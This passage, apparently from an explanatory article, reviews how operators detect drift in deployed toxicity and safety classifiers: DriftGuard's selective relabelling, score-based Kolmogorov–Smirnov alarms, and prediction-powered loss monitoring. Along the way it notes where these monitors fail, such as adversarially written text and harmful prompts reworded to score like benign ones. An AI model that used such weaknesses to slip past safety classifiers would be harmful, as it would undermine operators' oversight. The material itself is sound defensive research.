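*DriftGuard* uses human labels but tries to choose the most useful ones. Five kinds of monitor compare recent comments with older ones. If any monitor passes its threshold, the system updates the classifier on 800 examples. By design, 35% are toxic comments the classifier is likely to miss, 25% are attacks on identity groups, 25% are benign comments it is likely to flag, and 15% are cases it is unsure about. Like worst-case training, this emphasizes likely mistakes, but the mistakes come from new data.

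One test used earlier and later comments from Civil Comments. The other switched the data from one collection of toxic comments to DynaHate, whose writers tried to mislead classifiers. The table gives the share of toxic comments caught (recall) and overall accuracy.

| Update | Civil Comments, recall | Civil Comments, accuracy | DynaHate, recall | DynaHate, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 81.5% | 71.1% | 55.7% |
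| 800 random examples, balanced by label | 85.0% | 82.4% | 81.7% | 58.6% |
| 800 selected examples | 87.8% | 83.3% | 85.2% | 60.1% |

Part of the updated classifiers' improvement over the original may come from the threshold. The researchers set each updated classifier's threshold on recent data, aiming for 85% recall, but kept the original classifier's threshold, which was set on old data. On DynaHate, the classifier updated with selected examples had a recall almost exactly at that target. Moving the original classifier's threshold might also have raised its recall, with some increase in false positives. Comparing selected with random examples is fairer because both updates used recent data to set the threshold. Selected examples gave about three points more recall than random ones on each dataset.

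The system also needs more than 800 labels, because it uses labels to pick out the toxic comments that the classifier would miss. On DynaHate it used a pool of 3,000 labelled comments, half for selecting examples and half for setting the threshold. The paper notes that labels arrive late in practice and suggests substitutes such as delayed reviews or disagreement between models.

The results show why an operator should not rely on a single measure of change in the text. The general text monitor stayed below its threshold in both tests, but on Civil Comments, a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the share of comments attacking an identity group triggered a more specific monitor.

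### What a drift alarm can detect

An alarm can detect changes in the classifier's scores without labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. Its alarm uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the two sets in the share of scores below any given value. If 90% of the earlier scores are below 0.5 but only 60% of the latest ones are, the statistic is at least 0.3.

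In 800 runs with four classifiers and five kinds of change, the alarm detected 86.8% of changes without going off on a matching stream that had no change. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average. But the changes were large. Each stream began with 500 benign prompts and then switched to mostly harmful ones, so the alarm mainly had to detect a rise in scores. Leong stresses that the test measures how well the alarm detects changed scores, not lost accuracy. False alarms were 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic unless Leong recalibrated the alarm on representative prompts.

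Detecting a change is much harder on a service where 0.1% of prompts are harmful. Only about one in ten windows of 100 prompts would contain a harmful one, so even a complete change in how harmful users write would barely affect the scores. If their new wording scored like benign text, the alarm would have even less to detect. An alarm also doesn't give the operator good weights for retraining. When Leong estimated density ratios from recent prompts, the procedure failed for three of the four classifiers because it could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly.

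With some labels, an operator can monitor the loss itself. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many from another model. In its simplest form, the estimated loss is

average loss on unlabelled inputs, using the model's labels + average of (true loss − loss using the model's labels) on human-labelled inputs.

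Suppose the model's labels imply an error rate of 8% on the unlabelled prompts. On the human-labelled prompts, they imply 9%, but the true rate is 12%. The estimate adds the 3-point difference to the 8%, giving 11%. The alarm sounds only when a cautious lower limit on the average loss since deployment exceeds the original loss by more than a tolerance the operator sets. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however poor the other model's labels are.

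The test used a language model answering questions, with one human label and 15 unlabelled questions per step. The true average loss passed the limit at step 280. The alarm sounded at about step 500, compared with step 530 when it used only the human labels. With GPT-4.1, a better labelling model, it sounded at about step 450. The method therefore needed about 450 to 500 human labels to confirm a loss of accuracy on a task where mistakes were common.

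An operator can't copy this directly because harmful prompts are too rare. If 0.1% of prompts are harmful and the classifier goes from missing 10% of them to missing 50%, its overall error rate rises by only 0.04 percentage points. To notice such a change, the operator would have to monitor the loss on harmful prompts separately, which is expensive because labellers must check many prompts to find each harmful one.
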